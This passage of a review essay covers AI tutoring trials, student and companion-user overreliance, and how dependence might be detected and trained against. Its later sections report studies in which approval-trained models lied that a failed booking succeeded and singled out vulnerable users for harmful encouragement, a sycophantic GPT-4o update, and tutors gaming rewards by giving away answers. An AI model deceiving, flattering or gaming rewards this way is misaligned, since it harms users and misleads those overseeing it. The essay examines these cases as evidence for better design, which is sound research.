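Gregory Kestin and colleagues found a much larger effect in a Harvard trial, published in *Scientific Reports* in 2025 as *AI Tutoring Outperforms In-Class Active Learning*. According to KQED's *An AI Tutor Helped Harvard Students Learn More Physics in Less Time*, fewer than 200 undergraduates in an introductory physics course took part. Half studied one topic in class while the other half studied it with an AI tutor in their rooms, then they swapped the following week. Brief tests before and after each session showed that students learned more than twice as much with the tutor, in less time. They also felt more engaged and motivated.

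The class was a strong comparison because Kestin has students work on problems together before he explains anything. The tutor used the same activities and the feedback he had planned to give in class. Like GPT Tutor, it had the correct solutions. It was instructed to keep replies to a few sentences, reveal one step at a time, and encourage students to try each problem before it gave an answer.

There are two reasons to be cautious about the size of the gain. The tests came straight after the lesson, and rereading also looked effective on immediate tests in Roediger and Karpicke's experiment. Students also worked alone with the tutor but in a group in class, so the trial compared two whole ways of learning a topic and did not isolate the effect of the AI. Kestin considers the tutor best for introducing new material before class. When he tried it as a homework assistant, he saw promising signs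 for basic problems but not for advanced ones.

In both the Turkish trial and Kestin's, the tutors that avoided harm were those that withheld some help. In *AI Tutoring Enhances Student Learning Without Crowding Out Reading Effort*, Fischer, Rau and Rilke (2025) predicted that students would likewise learn more if they had to wait before using an AI tutor. They gave 334 university students 25 minutes to study a few pages of an economics textbook. One group had only the text, another could also question the tutor throughout, and a third got the tutor after ten minutes of reading alone. On a test without the text or the tutor, students with unrestricted access scored 0.34 standard deviations higher than those with only the text. Those who had to wait scored 0.13 higher, which wasn't a significant gain. The difference between the two tutor groups was marginally significant (p = 0.066), in the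 opposite direction to the prediction.

Students with unrestricted access asked a few questions at first and more as they read on. Those who had to wait for access sent a burst of long questions as soon as they got it, which may have interrupted their reading. Unrestricted access mainly helped students who knew less at the start and who said they were not prone to procrastination or distraction, so it may suit people who can already manage their own studying. As at Harvard, students took the test immediately afterward.

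The task probably explains why free access did no harm here. The students had no exercises to hand in, so the AI had no work to do for them. They earned 25 cents for each correct test answer and nothing for what they did while studying. In the Turkish school, practice problems counted towards students' final grades, so a student who copied a correct answer from GPT Base earned credit for it.

### Handing over judgement

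All these trials measured learning from a few lessons at most. Over a whole term, relying on an AI may make it harder to stop, because each piece of work builds on the last. In Cassee, Akirmak and colleagues (2026), *Surrendering and Reclaiming Judgment*, software students describe this happening to them. The study followed 43 students at the University of Victoria in Canada who designed and built a web application in teams and were encouraged to use AI. The researchers surveyed them three times during the course and held four focus groups after the project.

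Some students let the AI make design decisions, then let it write code they couldn't evaluate. They didn't understand their own program, so when it broke they had to ask the AI again. They were ashamed of depending on it, frustrated by its mistakes, and increasingly detached from their work. One called the AI an "intelligent gaslighter". Cassee and colleagues use self-determination theory to interpret this, suggesting that deadlines the students couldn't control reduced their sense of autonomy, and working beside something that seemed to know more than they did reduced their sense of competence.

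Other students kept using their own judgement or went back to using it. They had the AI work in small steps that they could test, edited its plans before it wrote any code, and asked it to explain what it had written. These strategies required knowledge of the software involved, which some students already had and others stopped to acquire. Several said that relaxed deadlines, and a lecture and lab on working with AI, had helped them do this.

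Focus groups can show how a problem develops and what it is like, including things researchers hadn't thought to ask about. The surveys' multiple-choice questions did not reveal that students were giving up their judgement; the researchers learned this from students' written and spoken comments. But focus groups can't show how common the experience is, and participants may echo each other or keep quiet about what embarrasses them. There was also no class without AI for comparison. Students have always ended up with programs they don't understand when a deadline is close and the tools are unfamiliar, so these interviews can't show how much AI adds to that.

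The account suggests a risk that a single-lesson trial would miss. If the algebra student copies her factoring this week, she will find next week's equations harder and have more reason to copy again.

### Which design features matter?

The results differ most by whether a student can finish the task without thinking. GPT Base would finish it for anyone who asked. Kestin's tutor asked students to try first, NUMI's pupils under the rule had to solve new questions, and the economics students had no task to finish. On this reading, whether students still have to produce something after getting help matters more than how much help they get or how soon. Giving marks for assisted practice undermines that requirement, and a school or developer could easily stop doing it.

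Withholding answers seems to prevent harm more reliably than it produces learning, since GPT Tutor prevented harm but didn't improve exam scores. Oreopoulos and colleagues suggest that its users may have lost interest once they realised it wouldn't give them answers, but these users sent more messages per problem than users of GPT Base did, and the number grew as they got used to it. Its hints may instead have made each problem go so smoothly that students never had to work out a method alone. NUMI and Kestin's tutor also divided help into small steps, so small steps alone can't explain the different results.

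Accurate help is probably necessary, and fairly easy to provide. GPT Tutor and Kestin's tutor had correct solutions to work from, and NUMI used a second check to correct and improve replies before pupils saw them. Time is a tighter constraint, because NUMI's conversations after mistakes took almost three extra minutes each. A tutor might do better to reserve them for mistakes that reveal a misunderstanding and let pupils fix slips on their own.

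These trials don't establish how a tutor should be designed. They compared AI tutors with different things (books, a good class, and software that already had worked solutions), so their effect sizes can't be used to rank the designs. Only the Tennessee trial varied a rule separately from the AI. The chatbot in the Taipei trial withheld answers from both groups, so that trial can't show what withholding them achieved.

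The students in these trials also had little chance to get help elsewhere. Staff in the Turkish classrooms kept students from opening other websites, the economics students' computers blocked the rest of the internet, and Kestin's team supervised the sessions over Zoom. At home, the algebra student can paste her equation into an ordinary chatbot as soon as her tutor asks what she has tried.

How often students would do so is unclear, but one study of ordinary use gives reason for concern. In *How students (really) use ChatGPT*, Ammari, Chen and colleagues (2025) analysed 10,536 messages from 36 undergraduates. Students tended to use ChatGPT more after it had apologised for a mistake, and less after it had declined a task without attempting it. The sample is small, the study measured continued use rather than learning, and refusing a task is different from giving a hint. But a company that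 tracks return visits might see the same pattern and make its tutor more willing to give answers. Developers can penalise a model during training for revealing answers, but that won't help a student who has already switched to another model.

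## How could a system detect which kind of use it is seeing?

A tutor cannot detect that the algebra student has pasted her equation into another chatbot, and a companion cannot detect whether the man in the new city went to the climbing club. Developers have to infer growth or compulsion from partial evidence. They can draw on usage logs, questionnaires, conversation text, tests without the AI, and follow-up weeks or months later. Each source provides some evidence about whether a person can stop, what the use displaces, what the person has learned or how they feel about it afterwards, but none covers all four.

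### Usage logs

Companies already log when each user opens an app, how long they stay and what they click. Hours of use are the easiest measure to calculate from these logs, but they can't by themselves distinguish absorbing growth from compulsive use. More time was associated with more learning in the Taipei trial, but with more loneliness in Fang and colleagues' trial.

The frequency of use and how much it has increased are more informative than the length of a single session. *Always Want to Use it for Everything* (Milton, Ajmani and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 290 Americans aged 18 to 25 who used general chatbots at least once a week. Of these, 74 agreed that they were dependent on chatbots. They typically used them several times a day and said their use had increased a lot, while the others typically used them several times a week and said their use had increased a little. Session length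 did not clearly distinguish the groups.

Some American states require companion chatbots to show a warning after three hours of use. Such a rule could miss someone who opens an app forty times a day for two minutes at a time. However, session length may still matter somewhat, because Milton and colleagues reported only large differences between the groups. They also relied on people's estimates of their own use instead of logs.

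What people use an AI for may matter more than how often they use it. *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use* (Suh, Hadley and Saha, 2026) followed up 114 adults a year after a five-week chatbot experiment. People with stronger motives for using AI, whether practical or social, reported more problematic use at the follow-up. Turning to AI to manage feelings or work through difficulties accounted for more of this link than frequency did, even when the original motive was practical. Loneliness, impulsivity and mental health status did not reliably predict problematic use, so a company probably couldn't identify at-risk users from their profiles.

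Suh and colleagues suggest that companies could infer the purpose of use from logs and watch for a drift toward emotional use. The algebra student's tutor, for example, might detect that she now spends most sessions discussing her parents' arguments. But this drift isn't evidence of compulsion by itself. The questionnaire they adapted counts using ChatGPT to relieve helplessness or anxiety as a symptom, so emotional use raises the score almost by definition. They also left out the question that comes closest to measuring compulsive use, which is about failed attempts to cut down, because it overlapped with another measure in their survey.

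Logs can contain more direct signs of lost control, such as a user repeatedly deleting and reinstalling an app, or saying good night and returning ten minutes later. A time limit that the user sets and keeps overriding is especially informative because the log records both what the user intended and what they did. Even then, the log doesn't show what the user gave up to stay. A night nurse who chats at three in the morning isn't necessarily losing sleep, and a user who seems to have stopped may have moved to a rival app.

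### Questionnaires

A system can use questionnaires to ask users about guilt, lost sleep and the wish to stop, which logs don't record. *Developing and Validating the Spanish Version of the Large Language Models Dependency Scale* (Tran, El-Haj and colleagues, 2026) describes five scales of dependence on AI, with between six and 18 questions each. Most use criteria from addiction research, so they measure preoccupation, withdrawal and loss of control. They usually combine different kinds of reliance into one severity score, so someone who uses AI heavily to save time can score about the same as someone who uses it to cope with loneliness.

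A newer scale, the LLM-D12, measures instrumental and relationship dependency separately. Six statements, such as "Without it, I feel less confident when making decisions", concern instrumental dependency. Another six, such as "I interact with it as if it were a genuine companion", concern relationship dependency. Tran and colleagues gave the scale to 386 people in Spain, whose answers fitted this division. Both kinds of dependency were associated with internet addiction.

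The LLM-D12 could therefore help a developer distinguish the student's reliance from the lonely man's. It is less useful for telling whether the student is avoiding effort. Tran and colleagues found little or no link between either kind of dependency and the need for cognition, or how much a person enjoys demanding thought. *Adaptation and Validation of the Turkish Version of the Large Language Model Dependency Scale* (2026) likewise suggests that people who enjoy thinking may be just as prone to instrumental dependency as others, because they use AI to handle complex information. According to the same paper, the scale's designers did not intend it to diagnose addiction.

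Milton and colleagues found a more basic problem, which is that existing scales agreed poorly with young adults' own reports of dependence. The 74 people who called themselves dependent scored higher than the others on several questions, but their overall scores on every dependence scale were still on the "disagree" side. They typically disagreed even with "I rely too much on AI chatbots", and strongly disagreed that they were emotionally dependent. Only five of them used chatbots for companionship.

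Participants described, in their own words, something different from addiction. They turned to a chatbot first for almost any question, used it to save time, and relied on it to handle schoolwork, decisions and their feelings. Many felt that their abilities were fading as a result. One programmer had noticed their coding skills decline while they spent more time reviewing code than writing it. Another participant felt almost helpless facing a new problem without a chatbot, despite knowing they could learn new things without one.

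The mismatch has two plausible explanations. The participants may use "dependent" loosely, as people do when they say they depend on their phones. Scales modelled on addiction may also miss the harm of passive consumption, which can occur without craving or distress. A student's own report may be better evidence than these scales that something is wrong, but it isn't good evidence of how much ability she has lost, since Milton and colleagues didn't test whether anyone's abilities had declined.

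### Conversation text

The text of a conversation shows what a person asks for and how they treat the AI. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, used language models to analyse 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude from one week in December 2025. Among other things, the models rated attachment and dependency on a scale from none to severe. Someone with mild attachment enjoys a routine with the AI but keeps an independent sense of self-worth, while someone with severe attachment might write that they don't know who they are without it.

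One group of conversations closely resembles what could go wrong for the lonely man. Over 50 to 100 or more exchanges, users asked Claude what to say to a romantic interest. Claude wrote complete messages, with emojis and instructions on when to send them, and the users appeared to send them with little or no change. Text can reveal this kind of passive consumption even when the user is active, satisfied and talking to people offline.

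To protect privacy, Sharma and colleagues analysed each conversation separately, so they couldn't tell whether someone had asked for one difficult message or had stopped writing their own. Over 95% of the model's ratings were within one level of a human's rating, but this is a lenient test on a four-level scale because it counts a mild rating of a moderate case as agreement.

### The Taxonomy of Relational Risks

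The most detailed attempt to detect overreliance in companion conversations is the Taxonomy of Relational Risks, which Nguyen, Li and colleagues presented in *From Reliance to Overreliance* (November 2026). They define emotional overreliance as dependence on an AI for emotional support that has become increasingly intense, compulsive, exclusive or autonomy-reducing. The taxonomy lists 14 behaviours relevant to overreliance and, separately, 35 relational harms. This separation allows researchers to test whether the behaviours go with harm, since someone can call a chatbot a friend for years without being worse off, or be hurt by one they have only just met.

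Nguyen and colleagues applied the taxonomy to conversations that adult users of Character.AI and Replika had donated to an earlier study. Three to five people read each transcript and labelled the user's messages, or turns, in context. They kept a label if a majority agreed on it. The table shows some of the behaviours they found in 114 conversations by 110 users.

| Behaviour | What the user does | Instances | Conversations |
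|---|---|---|---|
| Sharing private life | Confides about feelings, family, health or money | 608 | 35 |
| Genuine companion | Treats the AI as a friend or partner with experiences of its own | 457 | 58 |
| Parasocial trust | Treats its advice on personal matters as credible | 201 | 22 |
| Emotional dependence | Relies on it for comfort or relief | 178 | 16 |
| Emotional deference | Lets it judge their feelings or important personal decisions | 87 | 13 |
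| Exclusivity claims | Describes it as understanding or supporting them in a way no person does | 16 | 5 |
| No need to talk to others | Says that it reduces their wish for human company | 5 | 5 |
| Compulsive return | Reports coming back despite trying to stop | 1 | 1 |

At least one of the 14 behaviours appeared in 72 conversations (63.2%), but in only 9.8% of the users' 12,726 turns. Five conversations contained 61% of the turns with these behaviours. Relational harms appeared in 12 conversations (10.5%).

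The 63.2% figure does not mean that most companion users rely on AI too much. Confiding in the AI and treating it as a companion make up 62% of all instances, and many people use these apps to do both. Nguyen and colleagues stress that no single behaviour establishes overreliance or harm. The behaviours closest to compulsive use and to the loss of other relationships were the rarest.

Most of the harms were negative emotions, such as anger when a chatbot gave an unhelpful reply. One woman felt bad because a conversation made her realise she shouldn't have made fun of her boyfriend's interests. The taxonomy counts this as a harm, but it could equally be growth. It also lists dependency as a harm, although emotional dependence is already one of the overreliance behaviours, so some of the overlap between the two lists comes from how they are defined.

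#### What the role-play exclusion leaves out

Nguyen and colleagues started with 155 donated transcripts and removed 41 that consisted only of storytelling, because a character's words don't necessarily express the user's feelings. If the lonely man writes a detective story in which the hero tells his partner "I can't live without you", a detector should not conclude that he feels this way about the chatbot.

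Excluding fictional role-play makes sense for interpreting individual sentences, but it also leaves out a kind of use that can become compulsive. Role-play was the most common type in Shen and colleagues' collection of accounts by people who considered themselves addicted to chatbots. For such users, when they play and whether they can stop would be better evidence than what their characters say. It is also hard to decide which conversations to exclude. One of the 12 conversations with harms centred on a fictional breakup. The researchers sorted the transcripts by hand, but a company would need software to do this for millions of people.

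#### How well software found the behaviours

Nguyen and colleagues tested whether three open models (Gemma 4, Kimi 2.6 and GLM 4.7) could find the behaviours without special training. They tried different instructions, with and without examples, and combined the models' votes. Each detector looked for one behaviour and could read up to five turns before and after the turn it was checking.

The detectors were scored with F1, which combines precision (the share of alarms that are correct) and recall (the share of real cases found) into a number between 0 and 1. The minimum score was 0.70 for finding the behaviour and 0.80 for the average across turns with and without it. For 12 of the 14 behaviours, at least one configuration met both minimums. The detectors found no instances of the other two, compulsive return and users saying they no longer needed other people.

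The best detector of emotional deference reached 0.93, which is encouraging, but results will probably be worse in practice. The researchers chose the best of many configurations using the same conversations they used to report its score. Some detectors also had examples from very few people, and distress about losing the AI appeared in only two conversations. Most importantly, each test set had one positive example for every four negative ones, while positives were much rarer in the real conversations. Exclusivity claims, for instance, occurred only about once in 800 user turns.

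#### Acting on recurring patterns

Nguyen and colleagues recommend that companies respond to recurring patterns and combinations of behaviours rather than isolated messages. Asking a companion whether to end a relationship may mean little. There is more reason for concern if a user asks it to settle every disagreement, says that nobody else understands them, and becomes distressed when it isn't available. Responding to patterns also allows a user to have one bad evening without triggering an alarm.

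This is plausible, but the study couldn't properly test it. Only 63 users donated histories with usable dates, and half of these histories covered no more than about two and a half hours. The harms sometimes occurred alongside repeated behaviours, but the researchers couldn't establish that the behaviours came first. The sample also included only English-speaking adults willing to share intimate conversations. A larger study would have to follow people for months to see which patterns lead to harm and which fade when people's lives improve.

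### Why most alarms could be false

Rare problems are hard to detect even with a very accurate detector. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.15% of weekly users and 0.03% of messages show signs of potentially heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. Suppose 0.15% is the true rate, and a detector flags 95% of the people who have the problem (its sensitivity) and passes over 95% of those who don't (its specificity).

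Among one million weekly users, 1,500 have the problem, and the detector flags 1,425 of them. It also flags 5% of the other 998,500, which is 49,925 people. The share of alarms that are correct is

1,425 / (1,425 + 49,925) ≈ 2.8%.

More than 97% of alarms would therefore be false, and the detector would still miss 75 people who have the problem. It would wrongly flag about 40 million people a week if applied to the 800 million weekly ChatGPT users that Sharma and colleagues cite.

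In a test like that of Nguyen and colleagues, where one example in five is positive, 83% of the same detector's alarms would be correct. In a companion app where 10% of users had the problem, the figure would be 68%. A company therefore can't assume that a precision figure from a test set, or from another product, applies to its own users.

Requiring repeated alarms would help, and so would a more specific detector. The table shows the results for the same million users, assuming that errors in different weeks are independent and that the people with the problem still have it each time.

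| Rule for acting | People correctly flagged | People wrongly flagged | Share of alarms that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| One alarm | 1,425 | 49,925 | 2.8% |
| Alarms in two weeks running | 1,354 | 2,496 | 35% |
| Alarms in three weeks running | 1,286 | 125 | 91% |
| One alarm, with 99.9% specificity | 1,425 | 999 | 59% |

Real errors are unlikely to be independent. Someone who writes romantic fiction, or who is affectionate with everyone, may set off the detector every week. It is still worth requiring repeated detections, but the improvement would probably be smaller than in the table, and waiting would delay help for people who need it.

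The 0.15% estimate is uncertain for the same reason. If nobody had the problem, a detector that wrongly flagged one user in a thousand would still give a rate of 0.1%. OpenAI warns that its estimates may change materially as its methods improve, and compares the difficulty to testing for a rare disease. The problem may also be much more common among some users than overall. In its earlier study of emotional use, OpenAI found that a small group accounted for most of this use, and that platform-wide averages could hide it.

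### Gentle and severe interventions

If fewer than 3% of alarms are correct, a company can justify only a response that does little harm to users flagged by mistake. It might have the companion ask the man what he thinks before offering advice, or help him compare his options. Similarly, OpenAI said in 2025 that ChatGPT should help users think through questions such as whether to leave a boyfriend, rather than give them an answer. Nguyen and colleagues suggest matching the response to the behaviour, for instance by mentioning other sources of support when a user describes the AI as the only one who understands.

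Some of these responses, such as a plain goodbye, are reasonable for everyone, so a company can use them without detecting the kind of use first. Others would irritate users if they appeared too often. For example, a man who mentions once that his companion is easy to talk to doesn't need to be told that friends are valuable.

Locking an account, deleting a companion's memories or contacting a relative requires much stronger evidence. OpenAI has described notifying a contact the user has chosen, or a teenager's parents, when the user may need support. A false alarm could reveal an intimate relationship to someone the user had reason to hide it from. Nguyen and colleagues argue that more intrusive responses should require stronger evidence, and that automated detection alone should not justify a high-stakes intervention. When someone is in immediate danger, waiting may do more harm than a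 mistaken intervention, but emotional attachment alone is not such an emergency.

### Unaided tests and later follow-up

A system can infer little from logs and text about what someone can do without the AI. *The International AI Safety Report* by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) cites a study in which clinicians became 6% worse at detecting tumours unaided in the three months after they received AI support. Their results with the AI would not have revealed this decline. The report also mentions "reliance drills", in which organisations periodically test whether their staff depend too much on AI.

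A tutor could occasionally set an equation with the hints switched off. This would help distinguish challenge-matched practice from passive consumption, provided the student didn't get help elsewhere. It would not detect compulsion, because a compulsive chess player might pass every test. A companion could ask a user to draft a reply before it offers suggestions, but a good draft doesn't show that the user would send it or could have the conversation in person.

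Follow-up can fill some of these gaps. Two weeks later, the system could ask the man whether he wrote to his colleague, whether he has tried to cut down, and whether he is glad of the time he spent with the companion. His answers could also reveal regrets that a transcript doesn't contain. Sharma and colleagues found some users who had sent messages written by Claude and later told it that the words didn't feel like their own. But most people who regret following advice probably don't go back and tell the chatbot.

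People who have moved away from an app may not reply to follow-up questions. Without a comparison group, follow-up also can't show how much of any change is due to the AI.

### Signs of growth

Most detectors look for trouble. A system that did only this would treat the absence of alarms as success, even if the student had learned nothing. Developers could also track signs of growth, although any one sign can mislead on its own.

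A student who needs fewer hints may be learning. The tutor would have to compare problems of similar difficulty, since easier ones also take fewer hints, and check that her answers remain correct and that she hasn't just stopped asking for help. If she needed three hints to factor 2x² + 7x + 3 on Monday and factors 3x² + 10x + 3 with none on Friday, that is better evidence of learning than a fall in her total number of hints. It is also more direct evidence than the probability of mastery that knowledge tracing calculates from her answers.

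Transfer means using a skill on a task that differs from the ones she practised. She might factor equations correctly because the app always presents them in the same form. If she can also recognise that a question about the sides of a rectangle leads to a quadratic equation, her skill depends less on the app. With a companion, transfer would mean that the man uses what he rehearsed for his colleague in a conversation with a neighbour, though the companion would usually have to rely on his account of it.

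Stopping when a goal is met suggests that the user is in control. If a student plans to solve ten equations and leaves after the tenth, she is using the tutor for her own purpose. But a student who copies ten solutions in four minutes also stops when her goal is met, so developers need evidence of ability as well. An app can distort this sign by making it unpleasant to leave, so developers have to measure stopping in a version of the app that is easy to leave.

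The next table shows how a developer might combine these signs. No study has tested whether the four proposed combinations correctly distinguish growth, passive consumption and compulsion.

| Combined pattern | Possible interpretation | Proposed response |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer hints at the same difficulty, success on new tasks without help, and sessions that end at the user's goal | Absorbing growth | Continue, even if the hours are long |
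| More frequent requests for complete answers, with no improvement in unaided work | Passive consumption | Ask for a first attempt before helping |
| Repeatedly overridden time limits, returns soon after saying goodbye, and a stated wish to cut down | Compulsive use | Offer stricter limits and ask about sleep and other obligations |
| Rising skill together with failed attempts to cut down | Growth and compulsive use at once | Help the user stop, without making the activity more absorbing |

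The first two rows would be easier to test, because researchers could compare a tutor's classification with the result of a supervised exam. For companions, they would have to follow users for months, ask about control, relationships and regret, and check whether the combined signs predict those outcomes better than hours of use do. Until then, a developer should treat such a classification as a reason to ask the user a question, not as a diagnosis.

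### Privacy and mistaken intervention

The companions whose developers most want to detect isolation are also the ones users confide in most. Detecting a change in a user's behaviour requires some record of earlier conversations, which may include details about people who never agreed to the analysis, such as a sister's illness or a colleague's marriage. A tutor can often use only answers, attempts and hints, which reveal much less.

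A record of emotional dependence would also be commercially valuable, because it would show which users are least likely to leave and might pay most to keep a companion. Nguyen and colleagues warn that companies could reuse such signals to personalise products or increase engagement. They recommend collecting as little data as possible, telling users how the detection works and giving them control over it. They ran their own analysis on local computers, so the conversations never went to an outside model provider. A companion could perhaps run the detection on the user's phone and show the result only to the user, but nobody has tested such a system for emotional overreliance.

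OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes a narrower precedent for more urgent dangers. Its "safety summaries" are short notes about earlier conversations that may matter in rare, high-risk situations. ChatGPT keeps them for a limited time and uses them only for serious safety concerns. So far, they cover suicide, self-harm and harm to others, not emotional reliance. In OpenAI's internal evaluations, they averaged 4.34 out of 5 for factual accuracy, so some presumably contain mistakes. A mistaken note about dependence could make ChatGPT wary of someone in several later conversations without the user knowing why.

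Limits on collecting and keeping data make it harder to check a company's claims. Bengio and colleagues identify researchers' lack of access to real conversations as a major gap in the evidence. Donated conversations are one compromise, since users can decide what to share, but the people who donate may differ from those who most need help.

Even when a system correctly flags a problem, the right response can be unclear. When clinicians judged ChatGPT's replies in sensitive conversations, they agreed only 71% to 77% of the time. A response that helps one user find friends may take away another's only comfort at night. Nguyen and colleagues therefore want users, especially those likely to be affected, to help decide when a system should intervene. If the user is an adult who is not in danger, the companion can also tell him what it has noticed, ask whether he sees it as a problem, and let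 him correct the record if he doesn't.

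## What could a model be trained on instead of time spent?

A detector identifies compulsive use after it has started, but developers can intervene earlier by changing the reward used to train the model. The easiest rewards to measure are minutes of use and users' approval, and both can rise while users benefit less. Since 2025, researchers who train AI tutors have tried several other rewards, mostly with simulated students. There seems to be no comparable work on companions, so the case for any particular reward for companions rests mainly on reasoning and the results of the tutor experiments.

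### When use rises as benefit falls

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, explain how a company that sincerely wants to please its users can still serve them badly. In their example, a party guest eats nearly a whole bowl of potato chips, and the host has to decide whether to refill it. The guest may love chips, or may be hoping that somebody will move the bowl. The paper models each user as two decision-makers, an impulsive one that reacts to whatever is in front of it and a considered one that looks ahead. It treats the considered one's preferences as what the user really wants.

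Their model describes a feed of posts or videos, but exchanges with a chatbot can take the place of the posts. After each exchange, there is a probability q that the considered self still wants more. Each exchange it wants is worth v, and the same time spent elsewhere would be worth W. Once it has had enough, the person ought to leave, but with probability p an impulse carries them into another exchange anyway. Kleinberg and colleagues call p the "moreishness" of the content. The expected number of exchanges is

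1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p),

and the expected benefit is

(v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p).

In both formulas, the first term covers the exchanges the person wants and the second covers any after that. If the benefit would be negative, the person doesn't open the app. The table shows invented cases with v = 2 and W = 1.

| Chatbot | q | p | Exchanges per visit | Benefit per visit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original version | 0.8 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
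| Slightly moreish | 0.8 | 0.5 | 6 | 4 |
| Very moreish | 0.8 | 0.75 | 8 | 2 |
| As moreish as users will accept | 0.8 | 0.83 | 10 | 0 |
| More moreish still | 0.8 | 0.9 | None, because users quit | 0 |
| Worth talking to for longer | 0.9 | 0 | 10 | 10 |

Two of these versions average ten exchanges, but one gives its users a benefit of 10 and the other gives them none, so a company can't tell them apart by session length. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that if a company can change only moreishness, the setting with the longest sessions always leaves users with zero benefit. Sessions get longer up to that setting, and any further increase in moreishness makes users quit "cold turkey". In other cases, more compelling content is also better content, so use and benefit rise together, but only up to a point.

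The model is theoretical, and it assumes that people can predict how long a visit will last and will stay away if it isn't worth it. The Reddit users who kept deleting and reinstalling their chatbots evidently couldn't do that. Kleinberg and colleagues acknowledge that moreishness leaves out parts of addiction, such as the way past use changes later enjoyment. The model's conclusions are therefore probably too optimistic for compulsive users.

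It also leaves out the profit motive. Morgan and Ackerman argue in *Co-Creative Vulnerability* that pressure to retain users favours praising them and continuing conversations after people have got what they came for. Their position paper has no data, but the manipulative farewells that De Freitas and colleagues recorded fit the argument.

### Approval as a reward

Ratings seem safer to train on than time spent, because someone who dislikes a long conversation can rate it poorly. But people usually press the thumbs-up button in the moment, before they know whether the advice was any good.

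Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested what happens when such ratings become the reward. They took a small, safety-trained model and trained it further on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one setting, the model tried to book a flight, but the tool returned an error that the user couldn't see. Users disliked hearing about errors, so the model learned to tell them that the booking had succeeded. In another, users described a temptation such as drug use and gave good ratings to replies that encouraged them to give in, which the model learned to do within a few rounds of training.

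The researchers then changed the second setting so that only 2% of users rewarded harmful encouragement. The model learned to recognise these users from their profiles and gave them harmful encouragement, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. Its scores on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity hardly changed. A company that checked only average behaviour would probably have seen nothing wrong.

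Williams and colleagues chose settings where they expected problems, and no real people took part, so the experiment can't show how many users would reward a chatbot for harming them. But it does show that if a few such users exist and can be recognised, a model trained on approval can learn to identify them. For example, a model could easily recognise a lonely man who tells it that it's the only one who understands him.

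A milder version of the problem reached the public five months later. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a GPT-4o update that the company finished releasing on 25 April 2025. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The update added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and several other changes, which had each looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main reward that had been keeping sycophancy in check. This was an early assessment, and the company hasn't published an experiment that separates the causes.

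Before OpenAI released the update, some expert testers reported that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. But the automated tests looked good, the people in the A/B test liked the new version, and OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy. It released the update and began withdrawing it three days later. OpenAI wrote in its first statement, reproduced in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully accounted for how people's use changes over time.

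OpenAI then promised to add sycophancy tests and to block releases over behavioural problems even when A/B tests look good. Later research suggests that training on user approval can cause other problems besides sycophancy. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) reports a live test in which three versions of a model each answered at least a million prompts. Two had been trained partly on a prediction of whether the user would react with "Love". The more weight this prediction had in training, the more "Love" reactions the model received, but the version that gave it the most weight also began to end conversations unnecessarily. Training on approval can therefore distort a model's behaviour without making users stay longer, so a company can't catch the problem by monitoring for long sessions alone.

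Letting users choose between chatbots probably wouldn't correct this either, since more than half of the participants in Ibrahim and colleagues' experiment preferred the sycophantic one.

### TutorRL, in which giving the answer pays

Developers can reward a tutor for students' correct answers instead of their satisfaction. The Taipei tutor learned which problem to set next, while the systems described here mostly learn what to write once a student is stuck. Learning this takes thousands of practice conversations, so their developers use simulated students.

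Dinucu-Jianu, Macina and colleagues (2025), in *From Problem-Solving to Teaching Problem-Solving*, trained a small model as a maths tutor, using a method that later work calls TutorRL. The tutor discusses a problem with another language model, which plays the student. The student then attempts the same problem several times, with the whole conversation still in view, and the tutor's reward is the share of correct answers. The easiest way to raise this reward is to state the solution. To discourage that, the researchers had language models judge whether the tutor had given away the answer and whether it had been helpful. If any judge objected, the tutor lost a penalty, λ:

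reward = share of correct answers − λ (if a judge objects).

Suppose a student is stuck factoring 2x² + 7x + 3. The student answers correctly 95% of the time if the tutor states the factors and 65% of the time if it asks guiding questions. Without a penalty, stating the factors scores higher, 0.95 to 0.65. Subtracting a penalty of λ = 0.5 for stating them lowers that score to 0.45, so guiding questions score higher. But on a harder problem, where guiding questions bring the student to only 20%, stating the answer scores higher again with the same penalty, so a single value of λ can't be right for every problem.

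The next table compares different penalties on 500 new problems. The middle column gives the increase in the student's success rate after the conversation.

| Tutor | Increase in correct answers (percentage points) | Conversations in which it gave away the solution |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 11.3 | 29.3% |
| Trained, λ = 0 | 36.2 | 89.5% |
| Trained, λ = 0.5 | 30.9 | 25.1% |
| Trained, λ = 0.75 | 25.3 | 10.6% |
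| Trained, λ = 1.5 | 21.2 | 5.4% |
| LearnLM 2.0 (Google's tutoring model) | 4.3 | 0.9% |

With no penalty, the model produced the largest gain by this measure but taught the least, because the student could read the solution off the page. Tutors with low penalties also got around the rule by reducing a problem until the student had only to answer something like "2 + 3 = ?" Even a legitimate hint stays in view during the test, so none of the figures in the middle column measures unaided performance. Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues acknowledge that real learning is measured by a later test on related problems, which they call a more precise but very delayed signal. They didn't test the tutor with real students.

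### Hiding the tutor's words

*The Assistance Dilemma* (Macina, Kapur and Sachan, 2026) changed the test so that, after a conversation about one problem, the simulated student gets a variant with different numbers or a different story. Before the test, the program also replaces everything the tutor wrote with the word "(hidden)", so the student can use only its own messages. For example, the student would lose the tutor's line (2x + 1)(x + 3) but keep its own note, "I need two numbers that multiply to 6 and add to 7", and the same method would help with 3x² + 10x + 3.

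The reward is the student's improvement as a share of the improvement that was possible:

(success after − success before) / (1 − success before).

A rise from 40% to 55% earns a reward of 0.25, and so does a rise from 80% to 85%. A tutor that makes a factual error or gives away the solution loses this reward and receives a fixed penalty. Because giving away the solution no longer raises the student's score much, the developers don't have to balance the penalty against that gain, and they used the same settings for models of very different sizes.

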